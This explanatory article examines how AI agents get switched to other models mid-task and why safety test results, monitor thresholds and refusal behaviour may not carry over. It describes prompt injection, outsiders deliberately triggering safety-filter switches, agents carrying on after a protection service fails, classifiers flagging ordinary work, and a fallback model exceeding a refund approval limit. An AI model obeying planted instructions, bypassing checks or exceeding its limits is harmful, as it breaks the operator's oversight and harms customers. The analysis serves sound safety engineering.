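# Safety guarantees when an AI agent is switched to another model during a task

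## How an agent's model comes to be replaced during a task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The operator, meaning the company or person who deploys the agent, usually picks one model, called the primary model, and tests the agent with it. If the primary model fails to answer, or if software calculates that a cheaper model will do, a different model can take over partway through the task. Any such replacement is a substitution, and a model that takes over because the primary model did not answer is the fallback model. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes mid-conversation switches as routine in deployed systems and found that taking over another model's conversation can measurably change how well a model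 performs. It also notes that most evaluations still assume one fixed model throughout.

### The agent loop

An agent's model is easy to replace during a task because of the way agents run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, known as the harness, sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user message.

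Codex re-sends the full history with every call, so the server does not have to remember anything between calls. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) attributes most of a working agent's cost to this repeated reading of its prompt, tool definitions and history. Because each call includes the full history, the harness can send it to any model that accepts the format, so one model can answer call 11 and another can answer call 12.

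An agent that handles refunds and email for an online shop might have a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that allows refunds of up to $100 without human approval and forbids emailing anyone except the customer. A customer complains about three damaged items, and the task takes 30 steps, each with one model call. By the end of step 11, the agent has looked up the order, refunded one item, opened a courier's message that the customer forwarded, and checked the tracking number. At step 12 the primary model does not respond, so the call goes to a fallback model. The record of reasoning, tool calls and results up to that point is called the trajectory. The switch between models is the handoff, and the first 11 steps, which the fallback model did not write, are its inherited history.

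When the model is replaced, the harness keeps the system prompt, the tool permissions and the stored history, and passes them to the fallback model. The first refund has already been issued, and switching models does not reverse it, just as files edited by a coding agent stay edited. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) change, and so does the safety training embodied in them. The fallback model therefore has exactly the same power to issue refunds as the primary model had, but may have a different disposition about when to use it.

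The division is not perfectly clean. Bolin notes that changing the model in Codex also changes part of the instructions, because some are specific to each model. The loss of hidden reasoning is more serious. Many models write out private reasoning before they act, and the harness sends it back with later calls, sometimes in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking*, the company's API (the interface through which programs call the model) drops any reasoning that the new model cannot read. It returns no error, and the new model answers without that reasoning. Suppose the primary model had checked the tracking number at step 11 because it concluded that the courier's message looked forged. The fallback model could receive the record of the check but not the reason for it. Rules for tool calls can also differ, even between neighboring versions.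 Forcing a tool call returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic lists this among the changes from Fable 5.

### Five causes of substitution

Failover is the automatic substitution of another model after an error, a timeout, an outage or a rate limit, which is a provider's cap on requests. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* lists overload, failed authentication and dropped connections among the triggers for its Hermes agent. The failure can fall between two steps of one task: in a code example from Agno's *Fallback Models*, an OpenAI model makes a tool call, the next call fails to connect, and the harness tries an Anthropic model instead. A rerouted call may still reach the same model, since several cloud providers may offer it. In *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably*, Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, treats a change of provider and a change of model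 as separate problems, because a silent change of model can alter the agent's decisions. Sierra allows a change only to models it has validated beforehand, and in some cases allows none, for instance when the user is already watching a reply appear. Failover has little to do with the content of the task, and the refund agent may lose its model at step 12 because a data center is busy.

Routing for cost or difficulty replaces a model even when it is working well. A router is software that decides which model answers each request. Microsoft (2026) offers one that chooses among 28 models for every prompt. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes another, which scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, its success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Such a router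 might change the refund agent's model many times in 30 steps. Some software avoids this. LiteLLM, for example, has a setting that classifies only new messages from the user and keeps the decision for the steps that follow. InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how the stakes of a task are carried through a long agent session. For example, reading a short email at step 12 looks like work for a small model, but it may determine whether the agent issues a second refund.

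Fallback after a safety filter starts with a classifier, a separate program that checks requests for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifier declines a request, either before the model has written anything or partway through its answer, and the API can then run the same request on another model. Unlike a switch caused by an ordinary outage, this one depends on the content of the task. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. A customer's email containing a snippet of malicious code might be enough. An outsider who can put text in front of the agent may therefore have some influence over which model reads it next. The switch also tends to happen when the material is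 sensitive, and the replacement is often a less capable model.

A degraded mode is a reduced service that begins when the user has used up an allowance. In early 2026 Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program might fall back from the Opus model to Sonnet at a usage threshold. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes a newer variant, in which a user who dismisses a mid-session request to spend usage credits continues the turn on the default model. These arrangements change over time, and in September 2026 OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a smaller voice model at their limit. Some limits pause access instead of changing the model. Free ChatGPT users who reach the limit for custom versions of the chatbot must wait until the limit resets to use them again. Because an allowance runs down with use, degraded modes probably affect long tasks more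 than short ones, and late steps more than early ones.

An API provider can replace a model without disclosing it, and the operator's own settings stay the same. The harness requests a model by name, and the provider serves a different one under that name. Many names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends. Vstorm, which publishes a library for building agents, advises developers to pin a dated version because a provider can point an alias to a different version without notice, though it cites no case of this happening. Aliases will mostly change between tasks, but a task that is paused and resumed can start before the change and finish after it. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code session saved on Haiku 4.5 that can resume on Haiku 5.5. A provider could also, in principle, serve a cheaper model than the one it sells.

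### How long a switch lasts, and who learns of it

A router that chooses a model for each call may send step 12 to a small model and step 13 back to the primary model. Other switches last longer, and how long can depend on the cause. When the primary model is overloaded, Claude Code uses the fallback model for the current turn and tries the primary model again at the user's next message. When a safety filter causes the switch, the session stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back.

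A failover that lasts for "the current turn" can cover much of an agent's task, because a turn in Bolin's sense runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply, including every tool call in between. If all 30 steps of the refund task follow from one message and the failover happens at step 12, the fallback model runs the remaining 19 steps. On Anthropic's API, a long task may also switch back to the primary model without anyone requesting it, because the routing record that keeps a conversation on its fallback model lasts for about an hour and works on a best-effort basis.

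A substitution is disclosed if the user or operator learns of it when it happens. Otherwise it is silent, even if a log records the model's name and someone reads it the following week. Anthropic's consumer apps disclose substitutions with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Constellation Research reported that the company promised visible switches amid a backlash at the launch of Claude Fable 5. Disclosure is harder when an agent runs overnight unattended. The API response names the model that answered, but a harness can discard that field. Anthropic also warns developers that a refusal by the safety classifier arrives as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts errors will miss it.

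### How small failure rates add up

Substitution can be rare per call and common per task. If each call has a chance *p* of triggering a failover, and the calls are independent, a task of *n* calls includes at least one switch with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 40 calls and a 0.5% chance per call, this is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. At 200 calls it is 63%.

The 0.5% figure is illustrative. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers, reports that 5% of model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March, many of them because of rate limits. If every error caused a switch, the 2% rate would mean that 55% of 40-call tasks included at least one. That is far too high as an estimate of substitutions, because most harnesses retry a call before they give up on a model. Claude Code retries transient failures up to 10 times before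 it shows an error, according to Anthropic. The formula also assumes that switches are independent, which is doubtful because rate limits and outages come in bursts. For the same average rate, bursts concentrate the switches in fewer tasks, some of which have several.

The length of a switch affects the result even more than one might expect from these corrections. In a 40-call task with a 0.5% chance of a trigger on each call, the fallback model answers 0.5% of all calls if each switch lasts for one call. If the first switch lasts for the rest of the task, the fallback model answers about 3.8 calls per task on average, or nearly 10% of all calls.

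### What a safety guarantee is

A safety guarantee for an agent is usually a measured or bounded rate of unsafe behavior under stated conditions, rather than a proof. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent 300 times on emails with hidden instructions, and the agent never obeys one. If the runs are independent, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce a clean record in only 5% of such tests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This bound applies to similar emails and to an agent with the same system prompt, tools and model. From step 12 onward the model is different, so the bound still holds for the original agent but doesn't cover the one now running. Only limits enforced by ordinary code come closer to proof. If the refund tool itself rejects any amount above $100, it will do so whichever model calls it.

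Three properties are worth following across a switch, since operators rely on all of them and each can change separately.

A model refuses when it declines to do what someone asks. Its refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. This rate needs to be read together with over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, because a model that refused every refund would have a perfect refusal rate. A request declined by an outside classifier is not a refusal by the model, even though Anthropic's API also reports it as a "refusal".

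Tool-use restraint means not making a tool call that is harmful, unauthorized or planted by an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, usually to plant such a call. For example, if the forwarded courier message contains a line telling the agent to send the customer's address to a stranger, an agent showing restraint does not send it. A model can reliably refuse harmful requests in conversation and still make that call, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of restraint.

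A monitor is a separate classifier or model that scores the agent's inputs or behavior and can raise an alarm. Monitor calibration means setting the alarm threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarms, say one in every hundred harmless tasks. The shop would normally set that threshold on trajectories from the primary model. If the fallback model words its reasoning differently, or makes more tool calls for the same job, its harmless behavior may get higher or lower scores. The same threshold would then give a different rate of false alarms and might miss more real problems.

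## What a safety result for one model says about its substitute

A test of the refund agent might show one unsafe action in every hundred risky decisions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate like this depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to provoke harm, how they scored the results, which threat they had in mind and how they sampled. An agent's rate also depends on its tools and surroundings, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) accordingly treats the object under test as a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The rate depends, too, on the agent's history and often on a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect.

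The harness alone can make a large difference to how often an attack on a model succeeds. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted an attacker's text in places where agents keep information between tasks, such as memory files, then gave the agents harmless tasks. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol in 4.0% of cases in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 16.9% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety claim has to be about at least the model and harness together.

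The shop's measured rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, history, harness and monitor that was tested, and it no longer covers the agent once the model changes at step 12. Extending it to the new combination requires a further assumption, for instance that the fallback model is at least as safe as the primary model when it continues the primary model's work. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change.

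### Model difference and history effect

Call the primary model A and the fallback model B. Let R(B | A) be the rate at which B acts unsafely in risky decisions when it continues a history that A wrote. R(A | A) and R(B | B) are the rates when each model continues its own history. A switch from A to B changes the unsafe rate by R(B | A) − R(A | A). Adding and subtracting R(B | B) gives

R(B | A) − R(A | A) = [R(B | B) − R(A | A)] + [R(B | A) − R(B | B)]

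The first bracket is the model difference, how much more or less often B acts unsafely than A when each works alone. The second is the history effect, how much B's rate of unsafe action changes because it took over A's work instead of continuing its own. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any two models.

Side-by-side tests measure the difference between models. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe an agent as a model, an external state (such as a persona and memories) and an interaction protocol, and they replace only the model. They gave three models the same prewritten memories and then pressed them to break workplace rules. None of the models had built up those memories through its own work, so the measured change from model A to model B was by design the exact opposite of the change from B to A. Kang and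 colleagues note that memories accumulated by a particular model could make the effect of a switch depend on its direction, which their design cannot detect.

Khraishi and colleagues measured the history effect by having one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last turn. The effect is the second model's score after the switch minus its score when it wrote the whole conversation itself. Their published scores are enough to calculate both the model difference and the history effect for a real pair, although for answer quality rather than safety. On questions about a text, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5-nano averaged 0.689 alone and DeepSeek-v3.2 averaged 0.774, a model difference of +0.085. When DeepSeek took over from GPT-5-nano, it averaged 0.730, a history effect of −0.044. The switch therefore raised the score by 0.041, about half the gain that comparing the two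 models' solo scores would have predicted.

The history effect can matter even if the model difference is zero. Suppose the customer's three damaged items cost $140 in total, and the shop intends its $100 limit to cover the whole complaint. Model A refunds items one at a time and keeps a running total, so after a first refund of $60 it stops and asks for approval. Model B adds up everything still owed before it pays. Working alone, it would get $140 and ask for approval too. But if B takes over after A's first refund, it finds $80 still owed, which is under the limit, and pays. The shop has then refunded $140 without approval, which neither model would have done alone.

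*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden outcome can sometimes reach it together, if it requires a combination of capabilities that neither has alone. The theorem concerns what agents can do, so it doesn't estimate how often they would reach such an outcome. Similarly, in control theory, switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one, and the right pattern of switching can stabilize systems that are all unstable (*A note on the existence of stabilizing switching signals*, 2020). A cautious history written by A might likewise make B more cautious than it would be alone.

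The split has a practical weakness because B working alone might never reach the decisions that A's history leads to, perhaps because it would not have opened the courier's message. An operator who needs only the total change can avoid this by giving both models the same histories written by A and comparing what they do next.

### When risk causes the switch

Suppose A acts unsafely in 1% of risky decisions and B in 8%, and leave the history effect aside. If outages send a random 2% of decisions to B, the average unsafe rate is

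0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 8% = 1.14%

This is barely worse than A alone, and an operator could reasonably decide to live with it.

Now suppose a safety filter causes the switches, and it flags exactly the 20 risky decisions out of 1,000. B still handles 2% of all decisions, so a dashboard that tracks the fallback model's share of traffic would show no change. But B now makes every risky decision, so the unsafe rate on those decisions is 8%, and the expected number of unsafe actions rises from 0.23 to 1.6. If the filter caught only half of the risky decisions, the rate would be 4.5%. The average is wrong here because it weights B by its share of all decisions instead of its share of the risky ones.

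Even 8% may be wrong, because the material that triggers a filter is not a random sample of risky material. B might do worse on that material, or better if the filter mostly catches blatant attacks that B also recognizes. If an attacker can trigger the filter at will, the agent is only about as safe as the model that is easier to fool.

An overall average can hide a large difference on one kind of task, as tests of Claude Fable 5 show. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Vals AI scored the model once with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall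 score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filter has since become narrower, with about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks after an update, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). These scores measure ability rather than safety, but an overall average would hide a difference in safety in the same way.

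### How little ordinary testing reveals about the fallback model

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests of its agent, each with one risky decision, and 2% of those decisions go to B at random. At the rates above, it should expect 11.4 unsafe actions, compared with 10 if A made every decision. Chance variation could easily hide that difference.

Only about 20 of the 1,000 runs contain any information about B. If B makes no mistakes in those 20, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate is

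1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model with a true rate of 8% would pass all 20 such tests about 19% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs (Kaur's exact figure is 299), as in the shop's test with hidden instructions. If only 2% of runs switch, the shop would need about 15,000 runs to collect 300 from B.

Pooling the runs does not help, because the other 980 are evidence about A. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies routing to simpler models, calculates its safety bounds only from the cases routed to those models. Risk-triggered switches can make the problem worse, because the fallback model may never run if the test set contains little material that triggers the filter. Forcing a switch in every run solves the data shortage for one pair of models.

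The history effect also becomes harder to measure as the number of models grows. With *K* models, measuring every model difference takes *K* sets of tests, one for each model. The history effect depends on which model wrote the history and which model continues it, so it has to be measured for *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs. Five models give 20 pairs, and a router that chooses among 28 models, like Microsoft's, gives 756. At 299 runs per pair, testing all 756 takes about 226,000 runs, and this covers only tasks with a single switch.

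Results from Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to predict the effects of a switch without testing every pair of models. Across the 72 ordered pairs of their nine models, two numbers per model explained 70% of the variation in switch effects on one benchmark and 74% on the other. One number described how a model's history affects its successors, and the other how the model responds to histories written by others. It is unclear whether safety follows the same pattern, and a dangerous pair would be hardest to predict if its risk came from the unexplained variation. An operator with one primary model and one fixed fallback needs to test only the switch to the fallback, and the switch back if the agent ever returns to the primary model.

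### What survives a switch

A limit enforced outside the model, such as a permission or the refund tool's $100 cap, can still hold after the model is switched. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) uses this idea to formally prove that the running system stays safe if four assumptions hold. The proof represents the agent's possible actions as a Petri net, a mathematical model of a system's states and the steps between them.

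A safety guarantee that relies on checking an agent's actions requires every consequential action to pass the check before it takes effect. An agent that can call a service directly from a shell can bypass the check, so the guarantee depends partly on whether the model tries to. The original model may never have done this in months of testing, but its substitute might do it on the first day.

The formal model must also include every fact that safety depends on. In the $140 example, a refund tool that rejects any single payment above $100 would accept both the $60 and the $80 refunds. The tool still enforces this limit after the switch, but safety depends on the total refunded for the complaint. A tool that adds up all refunds for the same complaint would have stopped the second payment.

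The check also has to be working. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that when a protection service fails, agents often carry on without it. In one set of experiments, agents dropped protection after a fault in 314 cases and still completed the task in 284 of them, so a test that measured only task success would have missed those 284. This matters for failover because an outage that takes down the primary model could also take down a safety check that runs at the same provider. The guarantee holds only if the system blocks the action whenever the check cannot run.

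Refusals and tool-use restraint have no such protection, and B can still misuse whatever the permissions allow.

### Is a less capable fallback model safer?

Developers who switch models when a safety filter is triggered usually choose a less capable replacement on purpose. Anthropic reasons that its fallback model is less capable in biology and so cannot give a malicious user as much help. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes routing high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less cyber-capable model, apparently with a similar aim. This is a good argument about misuse, because a model that is less able to help someone make a weapon is less dangerous in that respect, even if it refuses less often.

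The argument is much weaker for an agent's own mistakes. Expected harm is the rate of unsafe actions multiplied by the average damage each one does. If B acts unsafely eight times as often as A, its unsafe actions must do less than an eighth as much damage on average for B to be safer overall. That might hold for weapons research, but it is unlikely for the refund agent, because sending a customer's address to a stranger takes one tool call and does the same damage whichever model makes the call.

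A weaker model might also be harmless because it fails to carry out harmful actions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* with 700 risky moments from real phone apps, recording whether each agent took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B, a small model, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, close to the 7.9% of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. But it did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases, and when it did take a relevant action, it chose the safe one 67% of the time, compared with 88% for Opus. GELab-Zero 4B, another small model, took the unsafe action in 41.5% of cases, so incompetence doesn't reliably prevent harm.

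If a weaker fallback model is safe only because it can't complete a harmful task alone, a mid-task switch may weaken that protection, because the stronger model has already done part of the work. The fallback model may inherit the right screen, the correct order number or a working command, and need only take the last step. Some indirect support comes from Khraishi and colleagues, who found that GPT-5-nano's success at following instructions rose by 13 percentage points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

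Capability is also a poor predictor of safety. When Zhang and colleagues tested models in Claude Code, attacks succeeded in 24.7% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.3% against the larger Sonnet 4.6, and 2.8% against Opus 4.7, which is from the largest of the three model lines. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) also found markedly different safety results among coding models of similar competence. Some pairs of models may differ little in safety. Anthropic's own assessment found similar levels of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, and Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback at launch. That comparison does not cover the history effect.

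Engineers build some systems in which a simpler backup is reliably safer. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system even though nobody can fully verify it. A simpler, verified controller takes over when the system approaches a state from which this backup could no longer keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, whose backup is a preset roll and pull maneuver. The backup is safer because engineers have verified it and because the switch happens early enough. Ordinary failover between language models guarantees neither, since the primary model can stop responding at any point, including just after it has sent a customer's address to a stranger. The shop could get closer to the Simplex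 standard with a fallback model that has no refund or email tools and can only summarize the case for a human.

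## How current products switch models, and cases where users were not told

When a safety filter declines a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic reruns the request on a weaker model in the same conversation, without taking away the agent's tools. Anthropic documents these switches in unusual detail, so its products are a good example of what an operator gets when a safety filter changes the model.

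### Anthropic's fallback design

Classifiers check requests to the Fable and Opus models for up to four kinds of content: offensive cybersecurity (such as writing exploits), biology and chemistry with both peaceful and dangerous uses, a narrow range of work on building frontier language models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. What happens to a flagged request depends on the category and on the model the user chose. The pairs below come from Anthropic's help page for Fable and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

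| Chosen model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier model development | Reasoning extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, 5.1 and 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

The choice of fallback model depends mostly on capability. Biology questions sent to Opus 5 stay with that model because Anthropic considers it less able than Fable 5 to carry out long, novel research projects that could lead to serious harm. Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology, so it has classifiers like Fable 5's, and the questions they flag go to Opus 5. The fallback model has its own safety filters and may also decline the request, in which case the user has to edit the message and try again.

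These pairs have already changed once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published at their launch in June, names a single fallback for all flagged requests, the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. The current product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. An operator who tested the June pair on biology tasks would have no results for the current pair.

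Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, switch models automatically by default and show a notice and a label identifying which model answered. After a switch, the model menu stays on Opus. Users can switch back to Fable at any time, but Anthropic warns that the same filter may trigger again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. This keeps the task on the model the user chose, but an agent running overnight would stay paused until morning.

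The classifiers check everything the model reads, so text from a third party can trigger a switch. For example, if a customer's email containing exploit code caused a switch to Opus 4.8 at step 12, the email would stay in the history and could trigger the filter again if someone restored the primary model. The classifiers also check saved memories, so a memory containing such text could presumably trigger switches in later conversations.

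An outsider may have some control over whether the agent switches models or stops. Exploit code leads to one fallback model and virology to another, while text asking the agent to print its private reasoning might stop the task, since that category has no fallback. This follows from Anthropic's published rules, which do not describe an actual attack of this kind.

### Switching through Anthropic's API

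Developers who build agents on Anthropic's API have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, a declined request comes back with a reason for the refusal. The easiest setting lets Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category. Anthropic applies this routing on its own servers and does not publish it in its list of models, so an agent's fallback model could change even if the operator changes nothing. Alternatively, a developer can name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Naming a model lets an operator stay with one it has tested, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted targets for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5.

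Only a classifier triggers this kind of fallback. If the primary model is overloaded, the API returns an error, and the developer's own software has to handle any failover. An agent can therefore have one fallback model for safety flags and another for outages, and each needs its own tests. If the safety fallback is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the refusal.

The fallback model's starting point depends on whether the program streams answers, as many do, receiving the text piece by piece as the model writes it. When a classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the fallback model continues from the text written so far but does not receive the reasoning or tool calls from that answer. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts it again. Suppose the refund agent's primary model had written "The order qualifies for a second refund, so I will"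 when the classifier stopped it. With streaming, the fallback model would continue from that conclusion without the reasoning behind it, whereas without streaming it would have to judge the question for itself. A test in one mode therefore does not cover the other, though few operators would think of streaming as a safety setting.

After a fallback, the API sends later calls in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic marks the handoff with a block in the response, but the later responses have no such block because no model declined those calls. If the fallback model took over the refund task at step 12, an operator who counted only the blocks could see one handoff and overlook the 18 steps after it. Each response still includes the name of the model that answered, and AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software,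 records that name for every answer. Subagents, which are further model calls that an agent starts through its tools, do not share the main agent's fallback setting, so a developer has to configure each one.

### Outages and spent allowances

Failover after an error usually runs through a gateway, software that forwards each of an agent's calls to one of several model providers. According to Sierra's published account of its gateway, each of its customer-service agents uses several models for separate jobs, such as classifying a message, calling tools and writing the reply, and each job has its own ordered list of permitted models. A failover can therefore replace the model that calls tools but not the one that writes the replies, so the customer might notice no change in tone.

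Sierra first tries to keep the same model by moving traffic between providers. If its gateway simply moved traffic from an overloaded provider to a second one, the second could become overloaded too, and the traffic would move back. Sierra avoids this by cutting a provider's traffic sharply at each rate limit and raising it slowly after each success, much as internet connections handle congestion. A gateway that switched between models without this kind of control could alternate in the same way, handing tasks to a different model each time.

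When capacity runs short, Sierra drops the least important requests first, and its gateway may retry them on another model, so low-priority work is probably switched more often. This makes sense if priority reflects how much harm a mistake could do, but less sense if it only reflects how long a customer is willing to wait. Sierra describes its design but doesn't say how often models change or how agents behave afterwards.

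Outage announcements can be vague about what is being switched. On July 20, 2026, a provider began returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Over about two and a half hours, the updates in *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) told users that GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic and advised them to pick a different model. The updates did not say where the traffic went, so users could not tell from them whether it went to another provider of GPT-5.3-Codex or to a different model. Test results for GPT-5.3-Codex would still apply only in the first case.

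Users can be told about a switch and still misunderstand it. When a subscriber to the code editor Cursor used up an allowance for premium models, the editor kept accepting requests for GPT-5.5 but ran them on Composer 2, Cursor's own model, and showed a pop-up message each time. The subscriber thought this was a bug. In the forum thread *Switched to Composer 2 after reaching API limit on every request*, Cursor replied that the switch was intended and agreed that the message was confusing. By then the subscriber had been sending between 80 and 420 requests a day for about a week, and GPT-5.5 had answered none of them.

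ChatGPT has used a fallback model that users could not choose. OpenAI said in its 2026 release notes that paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking would get GPT-5.4 mini, which it left out of the menu. Users who wanted to try it before relying on it would have had to use up their allowance first.

### Three cases from 2025

A router can fail even when every model behind it works. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an "autoswitcher" that chose a model for each question. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the autoswitcher had been out of order for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) confirms it. Presumably the router had been sending hard questions to a faster model that reasons less. Users could see that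 the answers were poor but could not easily tell why. OpenAI promised to adjust how the router chose models, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to request longer reasoning manually.

In the same month, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The model stayed the same, so this was not a substitution, but the case is useful because Anthropic later published figures. The servers were set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic on August 29 increased that share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted.

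Although only a small share of requests were misrouted during the incident, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, because each user could send many requests. Rare failovers add up over a long task in the same way. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too.

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, although users had been complaining since early August. Two other bugs appeared late in the month, with different symptoms on different hardware, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.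 An unannounced change of model at the same 0.8% rate could well be as hard to notice, particularly if the substitute wrote good answers and differed only in what it refused.

In the third case, OpenAI switched models deliberately. In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that another model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. It decided message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

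These switches were silent in practice, because users who did not suspect one had no reason to ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the router off and that it was not clear when switches happened. One subscriber complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Unlike a fallback for cybersecurity or biology, the router was meant to bring in a model better suited to the risky material, as one would want from a safety switch. Turley's statement gave no results showing whether the new model handled those conversations better.

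### GPT-5.3-Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which requires extra safeguards under the company's risk framework. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated February 5, said that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and that these measures might affect developers doing security work, but it did not mention that another model might answer their requests.

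A week later, a paying Codex user noticed that the agent had slowed down during the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, and the log entry posted in *Ask HN* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 had written a response in a session set to GPT-5.3-Codex. According to a later comment in the thread, the switching came back even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to prevent it.

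OpenAI's documentation says that classifiers routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, and that the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. OpenAI began switching models before it notified users. A message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said the company planned to add notifications throughout Codex. They first appeared in a test version of the command-line program. Before that, users could learn of a switch only by reading the logs or noticing that something had changed.

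The classifiers also flagged a good deal of ordinary work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected complaints from Codex's public bug-report page. One user had been tidying up an interface, with no prompts about security, and another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. OpenAI staff thanked a user for such a report and said it would help them tune the classifier. The reports don't establish how common false alarms were, because users who were flagged correctly, or who never noticed, had little reason to write in. Vaughan advises developers who keep getting flagged to choose a smaller model that is less likely to trigger the classifier, so a false alarm can lead to a second change of model, made deliberately by the user.

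OpenAI at first ran many of these checks on whole accounts instead of single requests, which was the most awkward feature for safety testing. A developer who tested a login system for weaknesses on Monday might have GPT-5.2 carrying out an unrelated database change on Tuesday, and nothing in the second task would explain the switch. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

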